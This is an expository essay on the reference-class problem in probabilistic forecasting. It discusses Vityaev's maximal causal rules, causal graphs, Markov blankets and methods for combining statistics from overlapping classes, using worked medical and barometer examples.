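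The search looks for extreme probabilities, so a badly chosen list of attributes can produce bad rules. Hempel's artificial class, made up of Jones and the patients who failed to recover, would give a rule that predicts no recovery with a higher probability than any medically sensible rule. Vityaev's definition keeps the outcome itself out of the premises but allows a disguised version of it. The theorem gives no way to identify such attributes, so someone has to use judgement to remove them before the search.

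### Patients without a forecast

The example so far is convenient because every group has a recovery rate of either 5% or 95%. Suppose instead that some strains are partly resistant, and that 60% of treated patients with those strains recover:

| Strain | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 760 of 800 (95%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Partly resistant | 60 of 100 (60%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
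| Fully resistant | 5 of 100 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |

The maximal rule for recovery is now "treated and ordinary strain → recovery", and the maximal rules for no recovery are "fully resistant → no recovery" and "untreated → no recovery". All three have probability 0.95. None applies to the 100 treated patients with partly resistant strains, so the forecaster has no rule for using the 60% figure for these patients, even though it is a good one.

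Even if 94% of these patients recovered, they would still have no forecast, because 0.94 is less than 0.95.

A discovery about a few patients can even leave many others without a forecast. Suppose eight of the 800 treated patients with ordinary strains carry a rare gene, nobody else in the table carries it, and all eight recover. "Carries the gene → recovery" has probability 1, so it becomes the only maximal rule for recovery. The other 792 patients lose their forecast, although 752 of them (about 95%) recovered.

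Vityaev's condition differs most from Hempel's in what it compares a rule with. Hempel compared a law with narrower classes that contain the patient. Vityaev compares a rule with every other rule for the same outcome, including rules about patients who have nothing in common with this one. This stricter test makes the proof work, but it leaves many patients without a rule. The theorem rules out contradictory forecasts for these patients only because it allows no forecast for them.

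If a forecaster accepts every causal rule instead of only the maximal ones, the contradictions return. The rule "treated → recovery" has probability 0.825, and "partly resistant → no recovery" has probability 0.675. Both probabilities are above their base rates, and the two rules make opposite predictions for treated patients with partly resistant strains.

Maximal rules can also be far too weak to act on. If 0.1% of all patients have a severe allergic reaction to penicillin, and the highest rate in any group is 2%, then the maximal rule for a reaction has probability 0.02. Vityaev's definition of prediction has no minimum probability, so the rule would predict a reaction for everyone in that group. Practical versions add a probability cutoff. *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (2026), which proposes a shared store of such rules for groups of AI agents, makes the cutoff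 an adjustable setting. *Don't Forget Imagination!* recommends adjusting it to manage risk. Raising the cutoff leaves even more cases without a forecast.

### Whether the rules are causal

Vityaev shows that each condition in a causal rule raises the probability of the outcome when the rule's other conditions hold. He presents this as Cartwright's definition of a cause relative to a background. But her background covers every combination of the outcome's other causes, while his includes only the other conditions in the same rule.

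The hospital example from the previous section shows the difference. If nobody records the strain, "other hospital → recovery" passes Vityaev's test with probability 0.9, against a base rate of 0.77. Cartwright's verdict would depend on which of the two causal graphs is right. If doctors send resistant cases to the city hospital, strain is one of the other causes to hold fixed, and the hospital makes no difference. If patients catch resistant strains on the wards, the hospital lowers their chance of recovery through the strain, so the strain should not be held fixed and the hospital is a cause. Vityaev's test gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the frequencies.

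Recording more attributes would remove some spurious causes. *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures* describes the typical case, in which a cause produces two effects, one slightly before the other, and the earlier effect appears to raise the probability of the later one. If the records include the common cause, and the earlier effect adds no predictive information beyond it, there is no reason for the search to add the earlier effect to a rule that already contains the cause. But a spurious cause that tracks the real one perfectly can still have a maximal rule of its own, as a barometer needle does for storms.

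A more basic problem is direction. If A raises the probability of G, then G always raises the probability of A:

P(G|A) / P(G) = P(A and G) / (P(A) × P(G)) = P(A|G) / P(A)

Every causal rule with a single condition can be reversed. In the table of 2,000 patients, 1,090 did not recover, and 190 of those (17%) had resistant strains, compared with 10% of all patients. "No recovery → resistant" is therefore a causal rule by Vityaev's definition. The maximal rule for resistance is "treated and no recovery → resistant", with probability 95/140, or 0.68. This rule is useful for diagnosis, but failing to recover did not make anyone's strain resistant. Many theories of probabilistic causation prevent such reversals by requiring causes to come before their effects. Vityaev's definitions do not refer to time, and he considers it an advantage that his rules can form cycles, in which attributes predict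 each other, because the usual causal graphs do not allow them.

*Don't Forget Imagination!* gives an example of a causal relation in an imaginary group of people, where those aged 16 to 24 with green hair have a 0.95 probability of not being researchers. But dyeing a researcher's hair green presumably wouldn't make them stop being a researcher. The paper points out that other definitions of causality don't guarantee consistent predictions. That seems fair, but most of those definitions are meant to identify what would happen if someone intervened, which is a different goal.

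The rules are easier to justify as causal when the data come from the learner's own actions. The same paper describes a simulated agent that moves around a grid and has to eat the courses of a meal in the right order. At first it finds that moving toward a dessert in front of it rarely leads to eating the dessert. The rule's probability rises to 1 once the agent adds the condition that it has already eaten the main course. If the agent chooses moves at random while learning, its records show what those moves cause. Hospital records lack this advantage because doctors do not choose treatments at random.

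Other work treats the step from such rules to causes as a separate problem. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) studies when programs made of rules with probabilities determine the effects of interventions, and is by its own account the first work to do so for programs of this kind. In philosophy, Papineau argues in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025) that defining causes by probabilities can't satisfactorily explain why methods for inferring causes from data succeed.

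Vityaev's rules are probably best understood as well-chosen predictors. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because its proof doesn't depend on the rules being causal.

### Learning the rules from data

The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows every probability exactly and has compared every rule. A rule can require, forbid or ignore each attribute, so 20 attributes give 3^20 possible premises, or about 3.5 billion, and researchers therefore use shortcuts.

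*Machine Learning with Probabilistic Law Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) describes a method that checks every rule up to a chosen number of conditions, then extends only the most promising ones, adding one condition at a time for as long as the probability rises. This can miss the best rule. The search might stop at four conditions because adding a fifth lowers the probability, even though adding a fifth and sixth together would raise it above that of any rule found so far. Checking every rule is impractical, since even deciding whether a short rule with probability 1 exists is NP-complete, and no known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in all cases.

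To classify a new case, Demin and Ponomaryov choose the applicable rule with the highest probability, whether or not it is maximal, and give no answer if several rules tie. This covers more cases but can produce misleading forecasts. For a treated patient with a partly resistant strain, the chosen rule is "treated → recovery", with probability 0.825. The method discards the more informative rule "treated and partly resistant → recovery", which has probability 0.6, because the extra condition lowers the probability. The patient therefore gets a forecast of 82.5%, although 60% of such patients in the records recovered, which is the figure Reichenbach's narrowest class would have given.

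Small samples cause a further problem, because a search for the highest probability favors chance results. Suppose that eight treated patients in a sample have blood type AB and all eight recover. If blood type makes no difference and 86% of treated patients recover, all eight would recover about 30% of the time. "Treated and type AB → recovery" would then have an estimated probability of 1, higher than that of the true maximal rule. A resistant patient with type AB blood who receives penicillin would fit both this rule and "resistant → no recovery", so the rules would again give contradictory predictions.

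In *Brain Principles Programming*, Vityaev, Kolonin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that estimated rules can conflict in this way. They filter the rules with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce an association at least as strong as the one observed. The test would reject the rule about blood type. But at their threshold of 1%, a search that tests 10,000 irrelevant conditions could still accept up to about 100 of them on average.

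They therefore add a score for how well a set of attributes L agrees with the estimated rules:

score(L) = sum of weights of confirmed rules − sum of weights of refuted rules

weight of a rule = −log(1 + ε − its probability)

A rule counts only if L contains all its conditions. It is confirmed if L also contains its conclusion and refuted if L contains the opposite. The small number ε keeps the weight finite when the probability is 1. At each step, the program adds or removes the one attribute that raises the score most, and it stops when no such change raises the score.

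With natural logarithms, a rule with probability 0.95 has a weight of about 3.0 and a rule with probability 0.9 has a weight of about 2.3. If the first predicts recovery and the second predicts no recovery, adding "recovery" raises the score by 0.7 and adding "no recovery" lowers it by 0.7, so the program predicts recovery. If two rules with probability 0.9 predict no recovery, their combined weight is 4.6 and the program predicts no recovery, even if both rules are based on largely the same patients. The program settles the conflict by a weighted vote, and the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting prediction is right. The program can also delete an observed attribute if the rules weigh against it. That may be useful for finding the typical member of a category, but it is strange to discard an observed fact about a patient.

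Vityaev and colleagues prove that the score gives the same predictions as the original method when the rules are the true maximal ones. Their proof relies on Theorem 1, so it needs the same exclusions.

One test used 30 identical copies of each of 12 digit shapes. The program found 55,089 rules and used them to recover 12 categories, one for each shape, without being told which shape each copy showed. Because the copies were identical, the test reveals little about how the program handles conflicts caused by noisy data. In another test, it sorted 2,784 users of a social network into 21 types based on 36 characteristics. One type was roughly a married woman living in her hometown who puts family first. The types sound plausible, but they were not compared with anything known independently about the users.

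A medical test offers better evidence about forecasting. *Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition* (Vityaev, Kovalerchuk and colleagues, 2011) reports rules learned from 156 breast-cancer cases, using features such as the number, volume and shape of calcium deposits. The rules diagnosed 134 of the 156 cases and were right in 115, which is 86% of those diagnosed and 74% of the total. Seven of the errors were cancers classified as benign. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 5.2%, calculated as a share of all diagnosed cases. As a share of the 73 malignant cases, the rate is at least 9.6%.

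Stricter cutoffs made the rules more accurate but left more patients without a diagnosis. The 30 rules with a probability of at least 0.85 were right 90% of the time. The 18 rules with a probability of at least 0.95 were right 96.6% of the time and made three errors, which implies that they diagnosed only about 88 of the 156 patients.

A radiologist who reviewed some of the rules trusted two of them but called a third risky, although it had made no mistakes on the test cases. That third rule predicted cancer from more than 30 calcium deposits with a total volume above 5 cubic centimeters and moderate density. Such deposits are signs of a tumor, not causes of it, so these rules use effects to predict their cause. That is fine for diagnosis, but it gives no reason to expect that removing the calcium would cure the cancer.

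## What a causal graph says is relevant

Vityaev's search doesn't distinguish between a tumor and the calcium deposits it produces, because each raises the probability of the other. A causal graph distinguishes them with an arrow from the tumor to the deposits. A forecaster who accepts a graph can work out from its arrows alone which facts about a case could change a prediction.

### The causal Markov condition

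The rule that connects arrows to probabilities is the causal Markov condition. It states that once a forecaster knows the direct causes of a variable X, nothing else in the graph helps to predict X except the effects of X, including indirect ones:

P(X | direct causes of X, any non-effects of X) = P(X | direct causes of X)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives a second form that is easier to calculate with. List the variables with causes before effects. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on all the variables earlier in the list. The Markov condition lets us drop every earlier variable that isn't a direct cause. For the barometer graph, needle ← air pressure → storm, the result is

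P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines prove that the condition holds if each variable depends only on its direct causes and on unlisted influences, and the unlisted influences on different variables are independent of each other. A graph that omits a common cause can break this independence. They illustrate the problem with an example the statistician Udny Yule published in 1903, in which half of all fathers and sons but only 10% of mothers and daughters have an attribute that is not inherited. In a mix of equal numbers of father-son and mother-daughter records, 30% of all offspring have the attribute, compared with 43% of those whose recorded parent has it, so the attribute looks inherited if the graph omits sex.

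The condition also seems to fail for some pairs of particles in quantum mechanics, whose measurements match without any local common cause. This exception is unlikely to matter for medical predictions.

### Chains, common causes and common effects

Three variables in a row can be connected in three ways:

```
Chain:          A → B → C
Common cause:   A ← B → C
Common effect:  A → B ← C
```

The patterns differ in what happens when a forecaster conditions on B, which means considering only cases where B has a particular value.

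The barometer is the usual example of a common cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The needle in the earlier version always tracked the pressure, but real barometers make mistakes. Suppose that the pressure is low on 30% of days, that storms follow on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days, and that the barometer is right 95% of the time. Over 20,000 days, the number followed by storms would be:

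| | Needle falls | Needle doesn't fall | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 3,420 of 5,700 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 3,600 of 6,000 (60%) |
| Other days | 35 of 700 (5%) | 665 of 13,300 (5%) | 700 of 14,000 (5%) |
| All | 3,455 of 6,400 (54%) | 845 of 13,600 (6%) | 4,300 of 20,000 (21.5%) |

A forecaster who sees only a falling needle first works out how likely it is that the pressure is low, and then how likely a storm is:

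P(low | falling) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.89

P(storm | falling) = 0.89 × 0.60 + 0.11 × 0.05 = 0.54

If the forecaster knows that the pressure is low, the chance of a storm is 60% wherever the needle points, so pressure screens off the needle from the storm.

Forcing the needle down removes the factor P(needle | pressure) from the product and leaves the other two alone:

P(storm | do(needle down)) = 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.215

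As with the child's push, this is just the rate for all days.

Screening off can fail if the records are too crude. Suppose a quarter of low-pressure days have very low pressure and a 90% chance of a storm, while the rest have a 50% chance. The average is still 60%, but if the log records only "low", a needle at the very bottom of the dial can raise the forecast from 60% toward 90%.

In a chain, conditioning on the middle variable also makes the outer two independent. Unprotected sex leads to AIDS only through HIV infection, so among people who already have HIV, how they caught it shouldn't change their chance of developing AIDS.

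A common effect works the other way around. Its causes can start out independent and become associated when a forecaster conditions on the effect. Lung cancer and allergies both cause coughing. Imagine 1,000 smokers with the same genetic risk, of whom 10% have lung cancer and half have an allergy, with no connection between the two. Of those with cancer, 90% cough. Of those without it, 70% cough if they have an allergy and 10% if they don't. The number with cancer in each group is:

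| | Cough | No cough | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 45 of 360 (12.5%) | 5 of 140 (3.6%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| No allergy | 45 of 90 (50%) | 5 of 410 (1.2%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All | 90 of 450 (20%) | 10 of 550 (1.8%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Allergies are irrelevant to predicting cancer among all 1,000 smokers, but among those who cough, having an allergy lowers the forecast chance of cancer from 50% to 12.5%. An allergy is another possible explanation for the cough, so a cough is stronger evidence of cancer in a smoker without one.

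In larger graphs, several paths may connect a fact to an outcome. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the general rule. A path is blocked if the forecaster knows a variable along it that is a common cause or the middle of a chain. It is also blocked if it passes through a common effect and the forecaster knows neither that effect nor anything it causes. If every path is blocked, the fact is irrelevant.

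### The Markov blanket

A forecaster can avoid checking every path for every fact by using the outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once the forecaster knows all of these, nothing else in the graph can change the forecast.

*A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) gives an example in which the blanket of lung cancer contains smoking and genetics (causes), coughing and fatigue (effects), and allergy (another cause of coughing). To see why these are enough, add yellow fingers, which smoking also causes, and write out a simple version of the product:

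```
P(smoking) × P(genetics) × P(allergy)
  × P(yellow fingers | smoking)
  × P(cancer | smoking, genetics)
  × P(cough | cancer, allergy)
  × P(fatigue | cancer)
```

The odds that a patient has cancer are the value of this product with cancer present, divided by its value with cancer absent. Any factor that doesn't include cancer is the same in both and cancels out. Only the last three factors remain, and their only other variables are the five in the blanket. Yellow fingers are not among them, though they would be useful evidence if nobody knew whether the patient smoked.

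If we ignore fatigue, the odds for a smoker in the table who coughs and has no allergy are (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 1. This is a probability of 50%, which matches the table.

### Finding the same class without a graph

The blanket seems to answer the reference-class problem. The forecaster would use the class of patients who match Jones on every variable in the blanket and ignore everything else. This class is homogeneous in Salmon's sense, relative to the variables in the graph.

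But a forecaster can find the Markov blanket without knowing any causes. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, define it purely by conditional independence, as the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. Someone with complete statistics on the variables could test sets of them until they found it. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, cite a theorem that such a set is the same as a smallest set of predictors that forecasts as well as possible.

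*Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (2021) points out that the blanket doesn't specify how its members are connected to the outcome. In the earlier hospital example, recovery's blanket contains only the strain under both causal graphs.

So for passive forecasting in one fixed population with known probabilities, a causal graph can at most break ties between reference classes that the full statistics support equally well. If the needle tracked the pressure perfectly, either variable would screen off the other, and the statistics would give no reason to choose between them. The graph gives a reason to choose pressure, but the forecast is the same either way.

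### Forecasting from symptoms

Causal thinking can make forecasts worse if it leads a forecaster to use only causes as predictors. All 1,000 smokers in the table have the same smoking history and genetic risk, so this forecaster would give each a 10% chance of cancer. Whether they have the cough or the allergy separates them into groups with chances ranging from 1.2% to 50%.

For the same reason, some causal definitions of homogeneity don't suit forecasting. Twardy and Korb (2004), in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, call a class homogeneous relative to a graph if no other variable in the graph, apart from the outcome's effects, changes the probability of the outcome. By this standard the 1,000 smokers already form a homogeneous class. Leaving out effects makes sense for defining causation, which is Twardy and Korb's aim, but a doctor diagnosing cancer needs the symptoms.

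Piccininni and colleagues compared eight prediction methods on 100,000 simulated datasets, each with 25 variables and 10,000 observations. One method used only the outcome's direct causes as predictors, another used every variable, and a third used the Markov blanket. They concluded that the Markov blanket was the best set of predictors. However, they knew the true graph in every simulation, and a hospital would not know the true graph for its own data.

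Real data support this. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the available variables were more accurate than models that used only causes. For the diabetes task, Nastl and Hardt classified only four of the 25 variables as clear causes and six, including high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes.

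This was a hard test for the causal models, because Nastl and Hardt counted a variable as a cause only if they were almost certain it was one. For hospital deaths, only five of 7,491 variables qualified. But they also tried a looser list of 1,445 possible causes, and across the tasks, models using the looser lists still predicted less well than models using all the variables.

*Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) notes that a model based on the blanket depends on the assumption that nobody will intervene on the symptoms. Cough medicine would make the forecasts in the table unreliable, much as the child's hand makes the barometer unreliable.

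### What the graph adds

Forecasters almost never have full statistics. For 20 yes-or-no variables, a complete table of probabilities needs 1,048,575 independent numbers (2^20 − 1). If each variable has at most three direct causes, a forecaster who knows the graph needs at most eight numbers per variable, one for each combination of its causes' values, or at most 160 in total. The forecaster can then estimate each number from far more cases. But this depends on the graph being right, since a missing arrow can bias the forecast however much data there is.

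A graph also helps when some variables are unmeasured. If nobody can measure the pressure directly, the needle becomes relevant again, and so does a second barometer. When two barometers with independent errors both fall, the chance of a storm rises from 54% to almost 60%. A forecaster can tell from the graph, before collecting any readings, that a second barometer is worth buying only if the pressure is unknown. Reddy and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain that variables that aren't causes often improve predictions because they can stand in for hidden common causes.

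Hidden variables can also make surprising facts relevant. Suppose that sensitive airways cause both coughing and sneezing, that pollen causes only sneezing, and that nobody has measured how sensitive a patient's airways are. A doctor wants to know whether the patient's cough is due to lung cancer. Sneezing suggests sensitive airways, which would explain the cough. But if the pollen count is high, the sneezing is weaker evidence of sensitive airways, so cancer becomes a little more likely. The pollen count therefore belongs in the Markov blanket of lung cancer, though few doctors would think to record it without first drawing the graph. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of such connections, which run through a series of common effects.

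### Learning a graph from data

Some of the graph can be learned from the same statistics. Meek, in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, describes a procedure that starts from a list of which variables are independent of which others, and under what conditions:

1. Link two variables unless conditioning on some set of other variables, or on none, makes them independent. In the barometer records, needle and storm are independent given pressure, so they get no link. That leaves needle – pressure – storm.
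2. Find the common effects. If two unlinked variables are both linked to a third, and the set that made them independent doesn't include the third, draw both arrows into it. Here the set does include pressure, so pressure isn't a common effect.
3. Draw any other arrow whose reverse would create a new common effect or a loop. In this case there are none.

The procedure ends with two links and no arrows, because three graphs fit the records equally well. They give the same forecast from any observation, but they disagree about what would happen if someone intervened:

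| Graph | Chance of a storm if someone forces the needle down | Chance of a storm if someone forces the pressure down |
|---|---|---|
| needle → pressure → storm | 54% | 60% |
| needle ← pressure → storm | 21.5% | 60% |
| needle ← pressure ← storm | 21.5% | 21.5% |

More days of records wouldn't help. Meek cites a theorem by Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links and the same common effects of causes that are not linked to each other.

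We can therefore infer causal direction from statistics where variables have a common effect. In the smokers' table, cancer and allergy are independent but become dependent once we condition on coughing. If there are no hidden common causes, the only graph of those three variables that fits this pattern is cancer → cough ← allergy. Otherwise, the same numbers could arise because one hidden factor causes both cancer and coughing while another causes both allergies and coughing.

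Background knowledge can determine more of the arrows. A storm can't cause an earlier drop in pressure, so dated records would rule out the last graph in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof by Pearl that a complete time order identifies a single graph if there are no hidden common causes, every combination of values is possible, and every arrow makes some difference to the probabilities.

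Meek's procedure also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, never because two influences cancel out. Twardy and Korb discuss a well-known example in which contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. They cite figures that one type of pill triples the risk and pregnancy multiplies it by twelve. If the pill always worked, the two influences would cancel exactly in a population where 2 in 11 women would become pregnant without it. The pill and thrombosis would then be independent, so the procedure would omit the link between them and produce a graph in which thrombosis causes pregnancy.

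Exact cancellation is presumably rare, but in a small sample a near-cancellation looks the same. Larger problems also need many independence tests. Li and colleagues describe the computation as prohibitive for large systems, even with methods that allow for hidden common causes, and they reduce it by splitting the variables into overlapping groups and combining the results. When Nastl and Hardt tried standard learning algorithms on their 16 tasks, the algorithms either failed to run or selected causes that predicted no better than those the researchers had chosen by hand.

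## When no statistics exist for the exact combination

A causal graph shows which facts about a patient matter, but a forecast also needs statistics on people who share those facts, and often nobody has collected them. In Venn's example, living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. John Smith is a consumptive Englishman, and there are no statistics for that combination.

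A second example makes the proposed answers easier to compare. Of 10,000 people, 1,000 have a disease. Classes A and B both have higher rates, and Jones belongs to both:

| | With the disease | Without it | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Class A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Class B | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 40% |
| Both classes | ? | ? | ? | ? |

### Answers that don't mention causes

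Reichenbach thought a forecaster in this position should make no forecast and collect statistics on the overlap. The known figures are consistent with almost any rate in the overlap, so any number would go beyond the evidence. The philosopher Paul Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, agrees that this policy prevents unjustified beliefs but finds it too cautious. If 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live at least twelve years, it seems reasonable to give a dachshund, which is both, a probability between 40% and 60%. Refusing to forecast also doesn't help a doctor who has to treat Jones today.

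Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng turned this thought into a general rule. When two classes compete, the forecaster uses the smallest interval that includes both figures. Jones's probability is then between 30% and 40%, and Smith's probability of harm is between 10% and 90%. Such an interval is consistent with both statistics and at least somewhat informative.

But this rule leaves no room for evidence to add up. Belonging to A triples the average risk and belonging to B quadruples it, yet under the rule someone in both has no higher risk than someone in B alone. In a later paper, *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn calls the rule arguably ad hoc. He thinks that if two classes have rates of 60% and 70%, and nothing else is known, someone in both should get a probability above 70%.

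Kyburg and Teng's system also behaves oddly when there are a few records of the narrower class. Christian Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, gives an example where a narrow class has a rate somewhere between 20% and 60%. If the rate in the wider class is exactly 20%, the forecast is 20%, because the two figures are compatible and the wider class's figure is more precise. If the wider rate is 19%, the figures conflict, and the forecast jumps to "between 20% and 60%". Kyburg acknowledged in *The Reference Class* (1983) that under an earlier version of his system it was hard to be sure which class was right.

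John Pollock gave a single number instead of an interval, by asking what is true of most classes with the known rates. Imagine forming class A by picking 300 of the 1,000 people with the disease and 700 of the 9,000 without it, all at random, and then forming class B in the same way. B takes 60% of the people with the disease, so it should include about 180 of the 300 in A. It takes 10% of the people without the disease, so it should include about 70 of the 700 in A. That makes about 250 people in both classes, of whom 180, or 72%, have the disease. In a large population, nearly every way of picking the classes gives a rate close to this. For classes with rates v and w in a population with rate u, Pollock's formula is

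vw(1 − u) / (u(1 − v − w) + vw)

Thorn thinks this is far too confident, since the forecaster ends up almost certain of the exact rate in a group that nobody has examined. He also objects to the formula's dependence on u, which Pollock defined as the rate among all objects whatsoever. If two classes each have a rate of 50% and u is 1%, the formula gives 99%. That would be reasonable if the 1% came from a relevant population, because each class would then raise the risk from 1% to 50%. But the share of gun owners among all objects, including stones, doesn't help predict whether someone owns a gun. The forecaster has to pick a sensible population for u, which means choosing another reference class. In Smith's case the formula reduces to 1 − u, so the result depends entirely on that choice. His probability of harm is 20% if 80% of all visitors to the island come to harm, and 70% if 30% do.

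Wallmann objects that methods of this kind treat real classes as arbitrary subsets of a larger group, which misrepresents how rates vary among real classes. The example supports him, because a random 1,000 of these 10,000 people would almost always have a disease rate between 7% and 13%, and class A has a rate of 30%. Class A is clearly not a random selection, so there is little reason to assume that its overlap with B is random either.

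Thorn's own rule needs no base rate. He pairs every member of A with every member of B and keeps only the matching pairs, in which both people have the disease or neither does. There are 300 × 600 = 180,000 matching pairs with the disease and 700 × 900 = 630,000 without it, so the rate among matching pairs is 180,000/810,000, or 22%. Jones is in both classes and necessarily matches himself, so Jones paired with himself is one of these pairs. Thorn argues that the set of matching pairs is more specific than either class, so anyone who prefers narrower classes should prefer its rate. The rule gives Smith a 50% probability of harm.

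A referee pointed out that the same construction works with triples. Matching one member of A with two members of B counts B's figure twice and lowers Jones's probability to 16%. Thorn replies that a narrower set, the triples whose second and third members are the same person, restores the original answer. Larger groups can change the answer again, so he proposes a limit on their size. He admits that he has no direct and compelling argument for the limit, but he argues indirectly that without a limit, similar constructions would undermine every inference from a frequency, even in the simplest case of a single class.

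The result for Jones is a bigger problem because his 22% is lower than the rate in either class, although both classes have well above the average risk. Thorn's rule treats 50% as neutral, so it counts 30% and 40% as evidence against the disease. Compared with the 10% base rate, both are evidence for it, but the rule doesn't use the base rate because it comes from a wider class. Pollock's formula gives the same answers as Thorn's only when u is 50%.

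### How causes change the answer

Suppose that A and B are symptoms, such as a cough and a fever. The disease makes each more likely, and the two have no other connection:

A ← disease → B

By the causal Markov condition, A and B are independent once the forecaster knows whether someone has the disease. Of the 1,000 people with it, 300 have symptom A, and 60% of those should also have symptom B, which makes 180. Of the 9,000 people without it, 700 have symptom A, and 10% of those should also have symptom B, which makes 70. Jones's probability is therefore 180/250, or 72%. The same calculation in odds shows that the sizes of the classes don't matter:

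odds given both = (odds given A × odds given B) / overall odds

= (3/7 × 2/3) / (1/9) = 18/7, or a probability of 72%

Pollock's formula is algebraically the same, so it gives the same answer. Picking the classes at random within each disease group makes them independent within each group, as the graph does. His rule therefore suits symptoms, although he did not derive it from any assumption about causes.

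Now suppose that A and B are causes, such as exposure to two different toxins:

A → disease ← B

Assume that people encounter the toxins independently and that each toxin has its own chance of failing to produce the disease, whatever else is present. Someone with both escapes the disease only if both toxins fail and everything else that could cause it fails too, so the chances of failure multiply. The average person escapes with probability 0.9. Being in A multiplies that by 0.7/0.9, and being in B multiplies it by 0.6/0.9:

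P(no disease | A and B) = 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) × (0.6/0.9) = (0.7 × 0.6)/0.9 = 0.467

P(disease | A and B) = 1 − 0.467 = 0.533

Jones's probability is now about 53%. Because the exposures are independent, 15% of the 1,000 people in A, or 150 people, are also in B, and 80 of those 150 have the disease.

A third possibility is that A matters only because it leads to B:

A → B → disease

Then B screens off A, and Jones's probability is B's 40%. All three graphs fit every known figure in the first table:

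| Role of A and B | People in both classes | With the disease | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent symptoms | 250 | 180 | 72% |
| Independent causes whose chances of failure multiply | 150 | 80 | 53% |
| A acts only through B | about 717 | about 287 | 40% |

The number of people without the disease is the same in the first two rows. The symptoms overlap more because the disease tends to produce them together, and the additional 100 people in the overlap all have the disease.

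A forecaster could use this to check a graph by counting the people in both classes, without any data on which of them are ill. A count near 250 would favor the symptom graph, and a count near 150 would favor the graph with two causes. The count isn't conclusive, because causes can also occur together for other reasons. For example, people who work with one toxin may often work with the other.

Venn's preference for judging Smith by his lungs makes sense if most Englishmen do badly in Madeira because they have healthy lungs, which the climate doesn't suit, and their nationality makes no other difference. The state of Smith's lungs would then screen off his nationality, and his probability of harm would be the consumptives' 10%. But if the English diet or English doctors also affect how visitors fare, his nationality still matters, and the two tables don't show how much.

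### Even-handed beliefs and knowledge of mechanisms

In 2017, Wallmann and the philosopher Jon Williamson compared four approaches to the reference-class problem. One was Pollock's, and another, borrowed from machine learning, bases the forecast on people who resemble the individual. Wallmann and Williamson saw some merit in the second approach, and it avoids picking a single class, but someone still has to decide which attributes count toward resemblance. And if there are no records of people in both classes, averaging the results of people who each belong to only one can't reveal that the combination is worse than either class alone.

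The third approach was objective Bayesianism. Its supporters treat a probability as a rational degree of belief, and they look for the most even-handed beliefs that the evidence allows. They measure even-handedness by entropy:

H(P) = −Σ P(ω) log P(ω)

The sum covers every possibility ω. The believer considers only the probability distributions that match the known figures and chooses the one with the highest entropy. For a die about which there is no evidence, that distribution gives each face probability 1/6.

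Williamson (2022), in *Bayesianism from a philosophical perspective and its application to medicine*, describes how this works when no dataset records every variable. An analyst draws a graph for each dataset, using links without arrows to show which variables are directly associated, and then merges the graphs. The maximum-entropy distribution obeys all the independences in the merged graph. Suppose one hospital has recorded A and the disease, and another has recorded B and the disease. The merged graph is

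A – disease – B

A and B are therefore independent given the disease, and Jones's probability is again 72%. The links have no arrows, so the method gives 72% even if A and B are causes, in which case the right figure is 53%.

Wallmann and Williamson judged their fourth approach, which adds evidence of mechanisms to objective Bayesianism, the most promising. A mechanism is the process by which something produces its effects, such as how a toxin damages the liver. Evidence of mechanisms can rule out some of the distributions that fit the data before entropy is used to choose among the rest. In Jones's case, if toxicologists know that A and B are independent causes whose chances of failure multiply, the answer is 53% and there is no need to maximize entropy. If they know only that adding one toxin to the other never reduces the risk, the rate must be at least 40%. The maximum-entropy answer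 already satisfies that condition, so it stays at 72%. Vague knowledge of a mechanism may therefore leave the maximum-entropy answer unchanged, even if it is wrong.

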